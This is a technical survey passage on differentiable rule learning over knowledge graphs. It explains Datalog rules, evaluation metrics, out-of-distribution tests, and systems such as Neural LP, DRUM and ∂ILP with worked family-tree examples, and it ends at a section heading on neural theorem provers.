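# Differentiable rule learning on knowledge graphs and relational data: how generalisation beyond the training distribution is tested, and what the tests show

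## Background: relational facts, rules and the ways a test can differ from training

Differentiable rule learning is a branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from relational data by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by adjusting numerical weights to reduce the error. A typical rule is that the parent of a parent is a grandparent. The rule mentions no particular person, so a system that has learned it from one family should be able to apply it to any other, including families with larger or more complex trees than those it trained on. Researchers have tested this expectation in many ways since about 2017, and the results depend heavily on the kind of test.

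### Facts and rules

The data usually form a knowledge graph, which is a set of facts that each link two entities by a named relation. Well-known knowledge graphs such as YAGO and DBpedia cover millions of people, places and films. *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot, 2023) describes such graphs as inherently incomplete because they hold only what people already know about a subject.

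Six people are enough to see the mechanics. Write r(X, Y) for "X is the r of Y", and take five facts:

- parent(Ada, Ben)
- parent(Ben, Dan)
- parent(Dan, Eva)
- sister(Clara, Ben)
- wife(Clara, Finn)

As a drawing, this is six dots joined by five labelled arrows. Now add two rules:

- grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z) ∧ parent(Z, Y)
- aunt(X, Y) ← sister(X, Z) ∧ parent(Z, Y)

The arrow means "if" and ∧ means "and". The part of a rule to the left of the arrow is its head, and the part to the right is its body. X, Y and Z are variables that can stand for anyone. A rule applies when replacing its variables with people turns every part of the body into a known fact, and the head then gives a new fact. In the first rule, X can be Ada, Z can be Ben and Y can be Dan, because the graph contains parent(Ada, Ben) and parent(Ben, Dan). The rule therefore gives grandparent(Ada, Dan). Ben, Dan and Eva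 give grandparent(Ben, Eva) in the same way. The second rule matches sister(Clara, Ben) and parent(Ben, Dan), and gives aunt(Clara, Dan).

Rules can also apply to newly derived facts. The rule great-grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z) ∧ grandparent(Z, Y) matches none of the original five facts, but after the first round it combines parent(Ada, Ben) with grandparent(Ben, Eva) to produce great-grandparent(Ada, Eva). Another round adds no new facts, so the process stops. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, call this procedure forward chaining.

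Rules of this kind are written in a language called Datalog. According to *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020), its two main restrictions are that every variable in the head must also appear in the body, and that arguments must be names or variables, not structures such as lists. These restrictions guarantee that forward chaining ends, because only a finite number of facts can be derived. For example, six people and six binary relations allow at most 6 × 36 = 216 facts.

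All three rules above are also chain rules (unrelated to the chain rule of calculus): the body is a single path of relations leading from X to Y. Many systems can learn only chain rules, but some useful rules have a different form. Suppose the graph recorded that Clara is Ben's sibling, but not whether she is his sister. To conclude that she is Dan's aunt and not his uncle, a rule would have to use the fact that she is Finn's wife: aunt(X, Y) ← sibling(X, Z) ∧ parent(Z, Y) ∧ wife(X, W). Finn, who takes the place of W, is not on any path between Clara and Dan. Reasoning that needs such a fact is called off-path reasoning.

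### The learning task

A rule learner has to find the rules itself. Evans and Grefenstette define this task using background facts, positive examples and negative examples. A solution is a set of rules that, together with the background, derives every positive example and no negative one. Suppose the five family facts are the background, grandparent(Ada, Dan) and grandparent(Ben, Eva) are the positive examples, and grandparent(Ada, Ben) and grandparent(Clara, Dan) are the negative ones. The candidate grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Y) fails because it derives grandparent(Ada, Ben), which makes Ada the grandparent of her own child. A candidate with the body sister(X, Z) ∧ parent(Z, Y) fails because it derives grandparent(Clara, Dan). The rule grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z) ∧ parent(Z, Y) is a solution because it derives both positive examples and neither negative one.

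Inductive logic programming, a field that dates from 1991, solves this task by discrete search through possible rule sets, for instance by starting with a rule that is too general and adding conditions. Evans and Grefenstette objected that this search breaks down when some examples are mislabelled and cannot handle ambiguous input such as raw pixels. They instead gave each candidate rule a continuous weight and trained the weights by gradient descent, which tolerates some bad labels and lets the rule learner train jointly with a neural network that reads the input.

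The first half of that complaint, about noise, applies less than it used to. Cropper and Dumančić note that most logic-programming systems relax the definition and look for rules that derive as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) compares two ways of scoring such rules, both of which cope with noisy data. Papers still present differentiable learners, such as *ANDRE* (2026), as robust to label noise, but the connection to neural networks is now the stronger argument for them.

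Another difficulty is that real knowledge graphs contain no negative examples. In the family graph, Ada is very probably Clara's parent, since Clara is the sister of Ada's child, but no fact records it. Under the closed-world assumption an absent fact counts as false, so a rule that predicts parent(Ada, Clara) loses credit for a prediction that is probably correct. Under the open-world assumption an absent fact is unknown, so nothing counts against a bad rule. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise, which assumes that if a graph lists one of a person's languages, it lists all of them. This also produces errors, since "Macron speaks English" counts as false if the graph lists only French for Emmanuel Macron.

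### Why a rule should carry over to new people

The main alternative to rules is to represent every entity and relation as a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, and adjust these vectors to fit the known facts. TransE, an early and influential method of this type, treats a relation as a shift in space and predicts r(x, y) when the vector for x plus the vector for r is close to the vector for y.

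Suppose a second family has the facts parent(Gita, Hal) and parent(Hal, Ines). The grandparent rule needs only these two facts to conclude that Gita is the grandparent of Ines. TransE has no vector for Gita, Hal or Ines, so it cannot compute a score. *Generalizing to Unseen Elements* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that a learned table of embeddings has no sensible entry for anything absent from training. The remedies are to retrain or to learn a procedure that computes a vector for a new entity from the facts around it.

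Teru, Denis and Hamilton (2020), in *Inductive Relation Prediction by Subgraph Reasoning*, draw the same contrast with the rule that people live where their spouses live, which works as well for a basketball player in an unseen graph as for the players in the training graph. However, only rules that name no specific entities have this advantage. Ott, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction*, give the example of a rule that anyone born in Amsterdam is Dutch, which is useless on a graph without Amsterdam. Rules also depend on the relations they name, so the grandparent rule cannot be applied to a graph that does not use the relation parent.

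Researchers therefore distinguish three settings. In the transductive setting, every entity in the test facts also occurs in the training graph. In the inductive setting, the test graph contains entities absent from training, but the relations stay the same. The system receives some facts about the new entities, as with Gita's family, and has to predict others. In the fully inductive setting, the relations are new as well.

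### Five kinds of shift

New entities are only one of the ways in which a test can depart from training. The evidence on rule learners concerns five:

- New entities: train on Ada's family, then ask who Gita's grandchildren are.
- Longer chains: train on grandparents, then ask about an ancestor six generations back.
- New shapes of derivation: train on aunts whom a sister fact identifies, then ask about Clara when only her marriage to Finn shows that she is a woman.
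- New relations: train on parent and sister, then test on a family graph that records godparents and guardians.
- Changed frequencies: train on families with many siblings, then test on families of only children, under the same rules of kinship.

Success on one of these is little evidence of success on another, as chain length and shape of derivation illustrate. In CLUTRR, a widely used benchmark of family puzzles, the training puzzles take at most four steps of inference and the test puzzles up to ten. Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) observe in *When No Paths Lead to Rome* that the most successful neural methods on CLUTRR exploit the fact that every puzzle reduces to composing relations along one path. Such a method can handle a path of any length and still have no way to bring Finn into the argument.

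Changed frequencies can sharply lower a model's accuracy, although they seem the mildest of the five changes because a system that had learned the rules would do equally well however often each kind of family appeared. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested this with small logic puzzles that included the rules in the question, so the model only had to apply them. They generated the puzzles by two procedures, each able to produce every puzzle in the space, with the same number of examples at each depth of reasoning. BERT, a neural language model, was trained on puzzles from one procedure and reached 95.5% accuracy on new puzzles from that procedure that needed six steps of reasoning, the greatest depth. It reached 57.3% on six-step puzzles from the other procedure, where guessing gives about 50%.

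BERT had the capacity to solve the puzzles, since Zhang and colleagues also set its weights by hand so that it solved every one. They traced the failure to statistical cues. For example, a puzzle with more rules is more likely to have a provable answer, and a model can use that correlation to improve its guesses without reasoning. BERT is not a rule learner in the sense used here, but any system trained on such data could pick up the same cues.

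A kinship experiment in *Project Auto-World* (2026) shows a larger drop. An Edge Transformer, a neural network designed for relational reasoning, was trained on family graphs of at most eight people. It gave exactly the right answer to 92% of queries on new graphs from the same generating program, but only 2% on graphs from another program that obeyed the same kinship rules. The two programs favour different structures, so the drop probably reflects both changed frequencies and new shapes of derivation, but the figures do not separate their effects.

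Frequencies can also change over time within a single graph. In *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting under Distribution Shifts*, Özdemir, Gastinger and colleagues (2026) generated artificial graphs of 2,500 entities over 100 time steps and changed the generating process at step 67. They tested seven forecasting systems under different changes and found that reshuffling the groups within which entities tend to interact hurt performance most. They found no earlier controlled study of this kind for such systems.

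### Measures

Two styles of scoring are most common, one for incomplete real graphs and one for artificial puzzles. On real graphs the usual task is link prediction, in which the tester hides some facts and the system ranks candidates for the missing entity. Suppose the hidden fact is parent(Ada, Clara) and the query is parent(Ada, ?). The system scores all six people and ranks Ben first, Finn second and Clara third. The graph already records Ben as a correct answer, so it would be unfair to count him against Clara. Filtered ranking removes every other answer that is recorded as true in the data, which moves Clara up to rank 2. Finn, a wrong answer, stays ahead of her. An unrecorded true answer ranked above her would also stay there and count as a mistake, because the filter removes only recorded answers.

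Each hidden fact yields two queries, here parent(Ada, ?) and parent(?, Clara). If two hidden facts in a larger graph give filtered ranks of 1, 2, 5 and 20, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by each rank, in this case (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05) / 4, or about 0.44. Hits@k is the share of queries with the true answer among the top k, so Hits@1 is 0.25 and Hits@10 is 0.75. Moving a true answer from tenth place to first raises its reciprocal rank from 0.1 to 1 but leaves Hits@10 unchanged.

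Rule learners typically give a score of zero to every entity that no rule reaches, so the way ties are ranked matters when evaluating them. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings in the Biomedical Domain* (2023) assigns tied candidates their mean rank. If the true answer were instead ranked first among tied candidates, a system that gave every entity the same score would get a perfect result.

Some studies classify facts instead of ranking entities. They pair each hidden fact with one false fact, made by swapping in a random entity, and measure how well the system separates the true facts from the false ones, often by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). Random guessing scores about 0.5.

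Exact match is the strictest measure and suits puzzles in which the rules determine the whole answer. The system must name every relation that holds between two people and no others. If Clara is both Dan's aunt and his relative, answering only "aunt" scores zero. Das and colleagues warn against treating ranking on real graphs and exact deduction on puzzles as the same test. Real graphs often require guesses that no rule strictly supports, and systems built for either such guesses or systematic deduction tend to do badly at the other.

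Ranking results depend as much on the candidates as on the formula. Suppose a graph has 10,000 entities, 1,000 of them people, and a system has learned only that spouses are people. It ranks all the people above everything else, in random order. If the tester mixes the true spouse with 49 random entities, only about five of those will be people, and Hits@10 will be above 0.99. Against all 10,000 entities, the true spouse is equally likely to hold any of the top 1,000 places, so Hits@10 falls to 0.01. With 49 other people as the negatives, it is 0.2, the same as random guessing among 50 candidates.

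Ott and colleagues found that the standard tests of inductive link prediction worked this way. They built a baseline that scores candidates only on whether they are of a suitable type, and ran it on the inductive versions of FB15k-237, a benchmark from the general-knowledge graph Freebase. When each query had 50 candidates, all random except the true one, the baseline averaged 0.938 on Hits@10 and ranked first of 14 methods. When the candidates were all entities, it averaged 0.300. Ranked by MRR instead, it only fell to seventh with random candidates. On WN18RR, a graph of word meanings without strong types, it did poorly even with random candidates, averaging 0.240.

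Testers began ranking the true entity against a small sample of entities because some systems take hours to rank every entity, and the method is still in use. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) ranks the true entity against 50 random negatives and averages the result over five random draws. Averaging makes the score less variable but doesn't make the negatives any harder.

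## Learning rules as weighted products of relation matrices: Neural LP and DRUM

Neural LP (2017) and DRUM (2019), two early differentiable rule learners for large knowledge graphs, apply chain rules by multiplying relation matrices. They give every relation a weight at each step of the chain and learn these weights by gradient descent. The matrices hold the facts about particular entities, while the weights concern only relations, so weights learned on one graph can be used on any other graph with the same relations.

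### Relations as matrices

We number the six people in the family graph from Ada (1) to Finn (6). The relation parent becomes a 6×6 matrix with a 1 in row i, column j if the graph records person i as a parent of person j, and a 0 otherwise. This matrix has three 1s, for Ada as a parent of Ben, Ben of Dan, and Dan of Eva. A person becomes a list of six numbers with a single 1 in that person's position, so Dan is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

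Multiplying the parent matrix by Dan's vector gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which stands for Ben, Dan's recorded parent. Multiplying the sister matrix by this result gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which stands for Clara. The two multiplications apply the body of the aunt rule, sister(X, Z) ∧ parent(Z, Y), from right to left, starting from Dan. Each entry in such a product counts the paths to one person, so it is above 1 when several paths lead to that person.

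Cohen (2016), in *TensorLog*, built a reasoning system on this correspondence. When several rules have the same head, TensorLog adds up their results. It also handles some rules that are not chains, such as a rule that a person with an infant child is tired. For this rule, it multiplies the vector of the person's children by the vector of infants, entry by entry, leaving only the children who are infants. However, the user had to write the rules, and training adjusted only numerical confidences attached to facts. To give a rule its own confidence, the user added an artificial fact to its body.

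### How Neural LP chooses relations

Neural LP, introduced by Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017) in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, learns which chain rules to use as part of training. It gives a weight to each relation at each step of a rule, because giving one to every possible rule would take too many. FB15k-237, for example, has 237 relations, or 474 with their inverses, which let a rule follow a relation in either direction. For each target relation, rules with bodies of length three need 3 × 474 = 1,422 weights, whereas a separate weight for every possible body would take 474³, or about 106 million.

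To answer the query uncle(?, Dan), Neural LP takes T steps, where T is a maximum rule length that the user sets before training. After each step it stores a memory vector, a weighted list of the people reached so far. The first memory, u₀, is Dan's own vector. Step t has two parts:

- Average the earlier memories: wₜ = Σₛ bₜ[s] · uₛ, for s from 0 to t − 1.
- Apply every relation to this average and add up the results: uₜ = Σₖ aₜ[k] · Mₖ · wₜ, where Mₖ is the matrix of relation k.

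After step T, one more weighted average over all the memories gives each person's score. The weights aₜ are called attention over relations, and the weights bₜ are called attention over memories. The weights in each set are positive and sum to 1. Attention over memories allows rules of different lengths. For example, if the final average puts all its weight on u₁, the answer comes from a rule with one fact in its body.

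A recurrent neural network, called the controller, produces the weights. Its only input is the target relation, here uncle, so the weights are the same for Dan as for everyone else. Training maximises the logarithm of the correct answer's score. Yang and colleagues split the training facts 3 to 1 into facts that fill the matrices and facts that the model must predict, so that the model can't look up the answer.

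Neural LP obtains readable rules by multiplying out the recurrence. It starts from an empty rule with confidence 1, extends it by each possible relation at each step, and multiplies the confidence by the weights used. It then divides each rule's confidence by the highest confidence for the same target relation. For the Freebase relation that gives the place of a marriage, the top rule combined nationality with geographical containment (1.00), followed by nationality alone (0.35) and place of residence with containment (0.24). Later formal analyses examined whether such a list fully describes what the trained model predicts.

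Most of the benchmarks needed only short rules, so Yang and colleagues also tested longer ones on an artificial map of 16 by 16 squares. The facts gave the directions between neighbouring squares, and each query combined several directions. Neural LP learned rules of six to eight steps accurately. The training and test locations came from the same map, so the experiment tested whether Neural LP could find long rules but not whether it could handle new entities.

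### Two true rules and two false ones

Neural LP's weights save a great deal of memory, but they cannot always keep two rules apart. Suppose the target is uncle, T is 2, and the training families support two rules:

- uncle(X, Y) ← brother(X, Z) ∧ parent(Z, Y)
- uncle(X, Y) ← husband(X, Z) ∧ aunt(Z, Y)

Neural LP starts from Y, so it needs parent and aunt at step 1, and brother and husband at step 2. Let it give each of them a weight of one half, and let each step work only from the latest memory. Multiplying out gives four rules, each with confidence 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25:

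| | parent(Z, Y) | aunt(Z, Y) |
|---|---|---|
| brother(X, Z) | 0.25 (true) | 0.25 (false) |
| husband(X, Z) | 0.25 (false) | 0.25 (true) |

One false rule makes a parent's husband, usually the father, an uncle. The other makes every brother of an aunt an uncle, which is sometimes right but wrongly includes the father if the aunt is his sister.

This affects predictions in a slightly larger family, where Ben also has a brother, Jon, and a wife, Kate, who is Dan's other parent. The graph also records that Clara is Dan's aunt, along with all the marriages and sibling ties. Dan's uncles are Jon and Finn. Step 1 gives 0.5 each to Ben, Kate and Clara. Step 2 passes half of each person's weight to each of their brothers and half to any husband. Jon receives 0.25 as Ben's brother and 0.25 as Clara's brother, for a total of 0.5. Finn receives 0.25 as Clara's husband. Ben receives 0.25 as Kate's husband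 and 0.25 as Clara's brother, which also totals 0.5. Ben, who is Dan's father, therefore ties with Jon and ranks above Finn.

The problem comes from the form of the model, so other weights would not remove it. Every entry in the table is a row weight multiplied by a column weight, which means the table has rank one. In a two-by-two table of rank one, the two entries on one diagonal have the same product as the two on the other. If both true rules have positive confidence, both false rules must too, and at least one false rule is as strong as the weaker true rule. A table with 0.25 for the true rules and zero for the false ones has rank two, so one set of weights per step cannot produce it.

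Attention over memories does not help with rules of the maximum length. These rules have to use every step in order, so the attention multiplies all their weights by the same factor. Shorter rules can escape the limit. With T set to 4, Neural LP could apply parent and brother in the first two steps, return to Dan's vector, apply aunt and husband in the last two, and average the two results, but training may not find this solution.

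Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019), in *DRUM*, proved a general version of the rank-one argument. Replacing the relations in any rule of length T, one position at a time, with the highest-weighted relation at that position never lowers the rule's confidence, and the process ends at the top-ranked rule of that length. Any two rules of length T are therefore connected by a series of single replacements, and every rule in the series has at least the confidence of the weaker of the two. If the only two correct rules have length three and no relation in common, the model must also learn at least two wrong ones.

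### DRUM's sum of several products

DRUM replaces the single product with a sum of L products, each with its own weights. For uncle, L = 2 is enough. One product puts all its weight on parent and then brother, and the other on aunt and then husband. In the larger family, Jon and Finn each score 1 and Ben scores 0. To allow shorter rules, DRUM adds a relation that links every entity to itself, so a step can leave the list of people unchanged.

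Sadeghian and colleagues proved that L products can represent any L rules with any confidences. Fewer may be enough when the rules overlap, since one product can cover "a brother or sister of a parent". But the user has to choose L in advance, and unwanted combinations return if the correct rules need more than L products. DRUM generates the weights with L recurrent networks that read each rule in both directions. All target relations use the same networks, so that they can share what the system learns about which relations can follow each other. For instance, someone who is a father is not also someone's wife.

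Sadeghian and colleagues tested the effect of L by comparing one product with four on three small datasets covering family relations, biomedical concepts (UMLS) and kinship in an Aboriginal Australian community (Kinship). With a maximum rule length of three, DRUM's MRR rose from 0.91 to 0.95 on the family data, from 0.77 to 0.80 on UMLS and from 0.57 to 0.61 on Kinship. Neural LP scored 0.88, 0.72 and 0.61, so on Kinship the extra products only brought DRUM level with it.

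For the inductive test, Sadeghian and colleagues drew a random subset of the test facts and removed from training every fact that shared an entity with them. Yang and colleagues had used the same design in 2017. The 2019 paper gives these Hits@10 scores, here in percent and rounded to one decimal place:

| Graph | DRUM | Neural LP | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| FB15k-237 | 29.1 | 28.0 | 0.5 |

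TransE was bound to fail because it cannot score unseen entities. The scores on WN18, a graph of word meanings, show mainly that very simple rules carry over to new entities. Yang and colleagues pointed out that many of the graph's relations also appear in inverse form, so if it records that a dog is a kind of animal, it often also records that animal has dog as a kind. *Logical Entity Representation in Knowledge-Graphs for Differentiable Rule Learning* (Han, He and colleagues, 2023) includes a baseline that relies on such inverses. In the ordinary transductive test, the baseline reaches 96.4% on WN18 but only 35% on WN18RR, a version designed to remove them.

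On FB15k-237, the harder test, Neural LP scored 28.0%, down from 36.2% in the transductive setting. DRUM's lead of about one point is weak evidence that it generalises better. The scores for TransE and Neural LP are identical to those published in 2017, so Sadeghian and colleagues probably copied them. Unless they also reused the random split, the systems were not tested on exactly the same questions. The test entities also came from the same graph as the training entities, with the same relations and much the same patterns. Of the five kinds of shift, the experiment tested only new entities.

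In the same paper, two computer science students also judged the rules. They received each system's list of rules for a family relation, sorted by confidence, without knowing which system had produced it, and marked the first rule that seemed wrong to them. For father, Neural LP's list had two correct rules before the first error and DRUM's had five. For sister the numbers were three and ten, and for uncle both lists had six. This fits the theory, but the study is small, with only three relations and two judges. It also measures only the order of the rules at the top of the list, not how many false facts the whole list would produce.

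The printed rules include errors from both systems. Neural LP correctly learned that a brother of someone's son is also that person's son, but it also gave high confidence to the false rule that anyone's brother is their son. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute this error to the relation the two rules share. DRUM's top two rules for brother are also invalid, because they infer the relation from a shared uncle or aunt, which cousins can also have.

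### Fixed length

Neural LP and DRUM both need a maximum rule length. On FB15k-237, raising it from two to three increased DRUM's MRR from 0.250 to 0.343 in the transductive setting. The maximum also restricts reasoning over longer chains, so a model trained with a limit of three cannot connect a person to an ancestor six generations back, even if it has learned the parent and grandparent relations correctly. A recursive rule, such as ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z) ∧ ancestor(Z, Y), does not solve this, because the ancestor matrix contains only recorded facts, not those the system infers.

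Ławrynowicz and colleagues describe RLogic, a system from 2022, which instead shortens a path by replacing two neighbouring relations with one until a single relation remains. For instance, it can replace "country of birth" followed by "official language" with "native language". If no existing relation fits, it uses a placeholder. In principle, it can repeat these replacements on a path of any length.

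### Chain-shaped bodies

A product of matrices follows a single path from Y to X, so it cannot use facts off that path, such as the marriage that makes Clara an aunt. Han and colleagues address this with LERP, which attaches conditions to each variable of a chain rule, for example that a person is somebody's son and therefore male. It builds the conditions from simple operations such as "has a relation to someone who...", "and", "or" and "not". As with chain rules, evaluating a rule takes a sequence of matrix operations, and the computation grows with the square of the number of entities. LERP reached an MRR of 0.970 on the family data, against 0.958 for DRUM, and 0.622 on WN18RR, against 0.486 for DRUM.

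The conditions in LERP are tree-shaped and cannot form a cycle. *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) allows both branches and cycles. It learns which relation, if any, connects each pair of variables in a rule. It keeps a weighted list of candidates for every variable and repeatedly narrows the lists until they are consistent with each other. The user limits the number of variables instead of the path length. However, the system can only score a pair when both entities are given, so to answer uncle(?, Dan) it has to try every entity in turn. Generating predictions for one side of the FB15k-237 test queries took about 40 hours on four high-end GPUs. Like Neural LP, GLIDR does not apply rules to its own conclusions.

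*Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) finds rules with a diffusion model instead of weighted products. A diffusion model is a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The paper's system, GRiD, uses one to generate the body of a rule as a small graph of up to six variables. GRiD first learns to reconstruct patterns sampled from the knowledge graph. It then generates rules and receives a reward based on how many known facts each rule covers and how often its predictions are correct. These measures are not differentiable, so GRiD uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model.

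GRiD's rules can be chains, branches, two relations between the same pair of variables (e.g. people are citizens of the place where they live and work), or larger cycles. To apply a rule that isn't a chain, the system splits it into chains, multiplies their matrices and combines the results entry by entry, much as TensorLog did for the parent of an infant.

With the total number of rules held constant, chains alone reached an MRR of 0.387 on WN18RR, the other shapes alone 0.316, and both together 0.451. Rules with the other shapes are stricter, so they apply to fewer cases, but they add information where they apply. They gave better results than chains for about 27% of the relations in WN18RR and for none of those in the family data, where relations such as sister already specify a person's sex. Cheng and colleagues split the facts of each graph at random and did not test on separate graphs,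 so their results do not show whether these rules generalise better than chains to new entities.

Comparisons with Neural LP and DRUM in these later papers also need caution. DRUM's MRR on Kinship is 0.61 in the original paper, 0.534 in Han and colleagues' paper and 0.330 in Cheng and colleagues' paper. This spread is larger than many of the improvements papers report, and different data splits may account for part of it.

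### Training on positive facts only

Neural LP and DRUM train only on true facts. In the larger family, the false rule about an aunt's brother raises Jon's score from 0.25 to 0.5. Jon is a real uncle, so training rewards the rule. The rule also raises the score of Ben, who is not an uncle, but the training objective does not penalise this. DeLong and colleagues warn that this increases the risk of false predictions, which can waste money or endanger health in areas such as drug discovery. Sadeghian and colleagues suggested adding negative examples in future work.

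Later systems use negative evidence without needing a list of false facts. Han and colleagues divide each entity's score by the total score of all entities, so a high score for Ben reduces the shares of Jon and Finn and increases the training error. GRiD's reward penalises a rule for predictions that are missing from the graph, under both the closed-world assumption and the milder one that Ławrynowicz and colleagues describe. Both systems can therefore penalise a correct rule when the graph is incomplete.

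## Learning rules by soft matching and soft proof: ∂ILP, neural theorem provers and conditional theorem provers

∂ILP, neural theorem provers and conditional theorem provers can, in principle, use the conclusion of one rule as a condition of another, whereas Neural LP and DRUM assemble a rule one relation at a time and cannot apply it to facts they have inferred. ∂ILP gives weights to complete rules and reasons forward from the known facts, while both kinds of theorem prover start from the query and reason backward. ∂ILP and neural theorem provers need far more computation than a product of matrices, and both often finish training without learning the right rule.

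### ∂ILP: weights on complete rules

Evans and Grefenstette's system is called ∂ILP, for differentiable inductive logic programming. Before training, the user supplies templates that specify how many new relations the program may invent, how many extra variables a rule may have, and whether the body of a rule may use relations that the program itself defines. ∂ILP then lists every rule that fits the templates. The rules cannot name entities, a relation can have at most two arguments, and each body has exactly two conditions, so longer bodies have to be split up using invented relations.

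Suppose the known relation is parent and the target is ancestor. A template with no extra variable and no recursion yields eight rules, including ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(X, Y). A template with one extra variable and recursion yields 58, including ancestor(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z) ∧ ancestor(Z, Y). ∂ILP defines a relation by a pair of rules, one from each template, so there are 8 × 58 = 464 pairs. Each pair has a positive weight, and the weights sum to 1.

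∂ILP keeps a number between 0 and 1 for every possible fact. At the start, known facts have the value 1 and all others 0. Each step t of forward chaining then updates the whole list of values, aₜ:

- For each rule, multiply the values of the two facts that satisfy its body. If several combinations of facts lead to the same conclusion, keep the largest product.
- For each pair of rules j and k, take the larger of their two results, cₜ[j, k].
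- Average over all pairs: bₜ = Σ w[j, k] · cₜ[j, k], where w[j, k] is the weight of the pair.
- Combine the average with the old values: aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + bₜ − aₜ · bₜ.

Suppose the correct pair has a weight of 0.6 and the other pairs are ignored. After one step, ancestor(Ada, Ben) has the value 0.6. The recursive rule can now use ancestor(Ben, Dan), which also has the value 0.6, so after two steps ancestor(Ada, Dan) reaches 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In the second step, ancestor(Ada, Ben) also rises to 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84, without any new evidence, because the same rule fires again on the same fact. With enough steps, even a rule with a modest weight produces values close to 1.

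Training compares the values after the last step with the labelled examples and adjusts only the weights. The user fixes the number of steps in advance, but the weights do not depend on it. Once training has settled on clear rules, the user can read them off and run them as an ordinary Datalog program on longer chains. Because each weight belongs to complete rules, ∂ILP also avoids the unwanted combinations that limit Neural LP. It can give weight to both correct rules for uncle and none to the two false ones.

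∂ILP can also learn some rules that need off-path reasoning. In one task it had to learn the relation "son" from facts about fathers, brothers and sisters. It invented a relation that holds for anyone who is somebody's brother or father, which amounts to "is male", and defined a son as a male with a given father. The sibling or child used to establish that someone is male need not lie on any path between father and son.

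### Why memory grows fast

∂ILP stores values for every possible fact under every pair of rules. Evans and Grefenstette calculate that the intermediate products take 3 × n × (number of entities) × (number of rule pairs) numbers, where n, the number of possible facts, is roughly the number of relations times the square of the number of entities. Memory therefore grows with the cube of the number of entities. In the ancestor example, with two relations and 464 rule pairs, 100 people need about 2.8 billion numbers and 1,000 people about 2.8 trillion.

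Giving a weight to each rule, instead of each pair of rules, would take much less memory. Evans and Grefenstette tried this design first but reluctantly gave it up because training got stuck on the harder tasks. They thought this happened because the model kept only the larger result when it combined rules with the same head, and so lost information about the other rule. The memory needed for pair weights ruled out larger datasets, and they tested ∂ILP only on problems with little training data.

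### Twenty tasks and 200 random starts

The 20 tasks cover arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs. For each, Evans and Grefenstette trained ∂ILP 200 times from different random weights and tested it on new background facts. In the father task, for example, it trained on relatives of Louis VII and Henry VIII and had to identify a father in another family. A run succeeded if its mean squared error on the test was below 0.0001. All 200 runs succeeded on 11 tasks, but the rates on the others varied widely:

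| Task | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Predecessor of a number | 100% |
| Son | 100% |
| Grandparent | 96.5% |
| Uncle | 70% |
| Adjacent to red (a graph node with a red neighbour) | 50.5% |
| Even numbers, by steps of two | 48.5% |
| Buzz (divisible by five) | 14% |
| Fizz (divisible by three) | 10% |

The same paper elsewhere gives 30% for buzz. Fizz is hard because ∂ILP has to invent "plus two", use it to build "plus three", and then apply "plus three" recursively from zero. When a run succeeds, the learned rules hold for numbers of any size, although the training data stopped at six.

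The paper also compares ∂ILP with Metagol, a symbolic rule learner that searches for programs directly, and reports that ∂ILP solved all 20 tasks and Metagol 17. The comparison counts Fizz as solved by ∂ILP, although nine in ten runs failed. A claim that ∂ILP "learned" a rule can therefore mean that a typical run finds it or only that some run does.

Evans and Grefenstette argue that the failures matter little in practice, because a user can start, say, 100 runs and keep the one with the lowest training error. If 10% of runs succeed, at least one of the 100 almost certainly will. They argue that choosing a run this way needs no test data, because ∂ILP can express only general rules and is therefore "doomed to generalise".

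This argument depends on the training examples, since a general rule can still be wrong. If all the uncles in the training family are fathers' brothers, the rule uncle(X, Y) ← brother(X, Z) ∧ father(Z, Y) has no training error but misses every mother's brother in a new family. Choosing the run with the lowest training error does not avoid this problem. Training on several families reduces the risk, and the paper used two separate sets of facts for some tasks.

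The user also supplies part of the solution through the templates. For fizz, the user told ∂ILP to invent two relations with two arguments each. Evans and Grefenstette call the need for templates the key weakness of such systems. They also tried running many templates in turn, but this took a large cluster of machines. Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics*, removed the templates by training a matrix with one row per rule and one column per possible condition. The user still chooses the number of rules and variables. Training also penalises any rule in which a variable outside the head occurs only once. This discourages rules such as the one that recognises an aunt by her marriage, because the variable for her husband occurs only once.

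A further experiment tested ∂ILP on unseen combinations. A separate neural network classified two images of handwritten digits, and ∂ILP had to learn from its output to tell whether the left number was smaller. Evans and Grefenstette withheld every image pair for certain pairs of numbers, so that training might include 2 with 3 and 3 with 4 but never 2 with 4. An ordinary neural network did worse as they withheld more pairs. ∂ILP kept about the same success rate with 70% of the pairs withheld, though some runs failed however many pairs they withheld.

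The success rates also depend on how ∂ILP computes "and". Replacing the product of the two values with their minimum lowered the rate from 96.5% to 61% on grandparent and from 10% to 1.5% on fizz, but raised it from 14% to 35% on buzz. The minimum depends only on the smaller value, so the larger one gets no gradient. Neural theorem provers use the minimum throughout.

### Neural theorem provers: matching by similarity

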